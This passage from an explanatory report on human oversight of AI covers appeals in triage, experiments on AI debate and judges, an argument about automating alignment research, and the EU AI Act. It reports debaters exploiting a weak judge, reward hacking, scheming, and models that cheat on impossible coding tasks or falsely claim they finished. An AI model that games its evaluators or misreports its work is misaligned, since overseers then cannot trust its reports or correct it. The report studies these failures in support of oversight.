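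The panel can set aside only the criteria for joining the list. Once a patient is on the list, the usual allocation rules apply, including the Transplant Benefit Score where relevant. The panel therefore cannot help a patient whom the score ranks too low because of a faulty prediction, which may be one reason the official review of the score recommended a right to appeal.

An appeal gives reviewers a specific reason to think that the rule does not fit the case, which the coordinator with an evacuation order lacks. A doctor might explain that a patient's rare disease is deadlier than the standard blood tests indicate, and specialists can judge that claim even if they disagree about how to rank patients in general. Appeals also help improve the rules. If many involve patients with the same disease, the people who write the criteria know to check how the criteria treat it.

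When human review depends on appeals, reviewers see only the cases that someone brings to them. A patient left off a treatment list stays off it if their doctor is too busy to appeal or does not know that an appeal is possible. Patients may not even know that an AI system has passed them over, so its operators should also review a random sample of cases in which nobody complained.

### Debate

All these methods assume that the overseer can understand the evidence. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant for cases in which AI systems know much more than the person supervising them. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who knows less decides which is right. The three researchers hoped that each debater would expose the other's false claims, and that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

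Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical of those views. They judged each claim true or false, then read arguments from two copies of GPT-4o on opposite sides and questioned both. In other sessions they questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for an answer picked at random. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and changed from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

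Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour arguments for what one already believes, was a serious problem with the single adviser. When the adviser defended a judge's mistaken answer, the judge corrected it only 19% of the time, or 9% for judges with mainstream views. Judges were also easily misled, abandoning a correct answer about half the time when the adviser argued against it. With debate, judges always heard the other side, and accuracy rose by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges.

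Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose their human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. They also tested AI judges that were weaker than the debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. These are some of the results from both studies:

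| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | Not tested |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is large, but each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. People who read a debate between two much better-informed AI systems still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several judges read a debate and voted separately, with more confident judges' votes counting for more. Discussing the debate afterwards did not significantly improve accuracy further.

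Discussion between AI judges could do harm. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy that alone held the correct view gave it up 26% of the time, while a copy that alone held the false view corrected it 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. An organisation that wants several AI judges should therefore avoid using copies of the same model.

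Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges' training data probably included most of the relevant facts, so the arguments gave them less new information. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the debaters could quote reference sources. After debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

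Developers also hope to use debate in training, where a judge's verdicts decide which answers a model learns to give. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate would make those verdicts more accurate. One AI system proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. They scored the judges by giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

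Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. It had no effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the pairings that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to rely on its objections without checking them. Further rounds of debate after a single independent critique made no measurable difference.

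Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on these verdicts. Carro and colleagues summarise two results from 2026 in which others trained models with debate. In one experiment, training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking (finding ways to score well without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on an AI judge's scores.

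### From known answers to judgement calls

All these studies measured success on questions with known answers. Fact-checkers had compared the COVID-19 claims with journal articles, and programs could test the code. Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements, which experts did not verify, but these were still statements of fact. The results would carry over to judgement calls only if several conditions held.

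Debate helps a judge only when there is something for a debater to expose. A debater who claims that supersonic airliners never existed has to deny evidence that the opponent can produce. But if one debater argues for the larger district and the other for the hospital, both can be completely honest and neither can refute the other. The judge may then choose the better speaker or the side they already favoured.

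The debaters must also have useful information that the judge lacks. An AI system may have far more information than the coordinator about floods and hospitals, and a debate could reveal a consequence that the coordinator had missed. But the system has no similar advantage in determining how much the coordinator ought to care about each group of people.

The judge needs a way to check what the debaters say. In the programming tasks, a judge could work through a critic's counterexample. The coordinator can check a claim about a road in the same way, but may have no fact to look up when a debater says a priority is unfair.

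Finally, the debate must cover the real options. Four districts can be ordered in 24 ways, and a debate over only two of these orders could leave out the one the coordinator would have preferred.

Debate could still be useful for the factual parts of a judgement call, and for showing the coordinator what each choice would sacrifice. A 2025 study by Carro and several of the same colleagues used subjective questions and found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. Such a study cannot show which side should have won. To test whether debate helps people apply their own priorities, researchers could ask judges to state them beforehand, then check whether judges who stated the same priorities agree more often after a debate than without one. They could also give the better arguments to the other side, or swap the speaking order, since the debate has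 not helped the judge decide if the verdict depends on who spoke last.

### An argument about fuzzy research tasks

Human oversight also matters for AI systems that do research on the safety of other AI systems. Some developers plan to automate much of the work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that this could go badly wrong even if the AI researchers are not trying to deceive anyone. Their main concern is "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which reasonable experts may disagree. People can judge some of these reliably, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but their judgement of others is systematically flawed. The argument runs roughly as follows:

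1. Before developers release a more capable AI system, they need a reliable estimate of the chance that it is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own.
2. Making that estimate involves fuzzy tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding what a laboratory test shows about behaviour outside the laboratory.
3. AI researchers trained on human feedback will therefore make mistakes that people miss, and these will be harder to find than the mistakes of human researchers.
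4. Developers cannot rely on experience to reveal the mistakes, because releasing a scheming system could be catastrophic.
5. So AI researchers must do these tasks reliably from the start, and nobody yet has a proven way to train them to do so.

Most people would agree that developers need such an estimate, although some think the risk of scheming is small. These fuzzy tasks differ from choosing between two evacuation priorities because whether a system is scheming is a fact, even if nobody can observe it directly.

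Bowkis and colleagues support the claim about people's poor judgement with examples from the history of science. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", which does not exist. Bowkis and colleagues agree that physics corrected this mistake and has made enormous progress since, but point out that it did so through repeated experiments, which are harder to run safely when the question is whether a powerful AI system will turn against its developers.

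The second task they worry about is combining evidence. Suppose developers begin by thinking that a system is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten research papers then conclude that it is safe, and each was twice as likely to reach this conclusion if the system is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety are 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and so amount to a single test, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance is 33%. Developers who wrongly treated the papers as independent would therefore underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of more than 300, even if every paper were sound.

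Human researchers also share assumptions, so the argument depends on the claim that AI makes the problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to think it does. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, and copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. AI systems can also produce more research than people can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

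These reasons are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. Bowkis and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. Evaluators caught this behaviour because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the figures are evidence that AI systems make misleading claims, but not that reviewers miss them. Reviewers can also use AI systems themselves. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another tries to find them with AI assistance. This would be a planted-error trial for research, and could show whether people catch enough of the errors.

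An optimist might also argue that developers can learn from experience by studying weaker systems, whose misbehaviour does little damage, and releasing stronger ones gradually. Bowkis and colleagues accept that they can test their methods reliably on systems less capable than people, but worry that the methods may stop working on more capable systems, where a failure would matter most.

The last step depends on two approaches to training. Developers could train AI researchers on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over, but they can't measure whether it does if they can't judge the harder task. Or they could break a hard task into easier ones, using debate or a similar method. Some of the parts would still require judgement, and someone would have to combine the correlated results. Either approach could still work. Breaking up a task helps as long as people judge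 the parts better than the whole. Researchers can also practise on questions that experts can answer and laypeople cannot, or on research finished after a model's training ended, and then compare the verdicts with the known results.

The argument shows how human oversight could fail unnoticed, but not how likely this is. It is most convincing as a reason not to treat a reviewer's approval as proof that the research is right. This caution also applies to judgement calls. An AI system that learns from coordinators' approval may learn which reasons they find persuasive and attach those reasons to whatever order it recommends.

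### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many that sort job applicants, prioritise emergency patients or dispatch emergency services. It exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to military planning tools like those in the DASH experiments.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system. For some uses of face recognition and similar technology, two people must generally confirm a match separately before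 anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them.

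Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had just completed 20 hours of training on AI and were free to ignore its advice, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores. A hospital could test its oversight by planting errors in practice cases and counting how many its staff catch. When there is no right answer, it could show different staff opposite recommendations for the same practice case and see how many approve whatever they receive.
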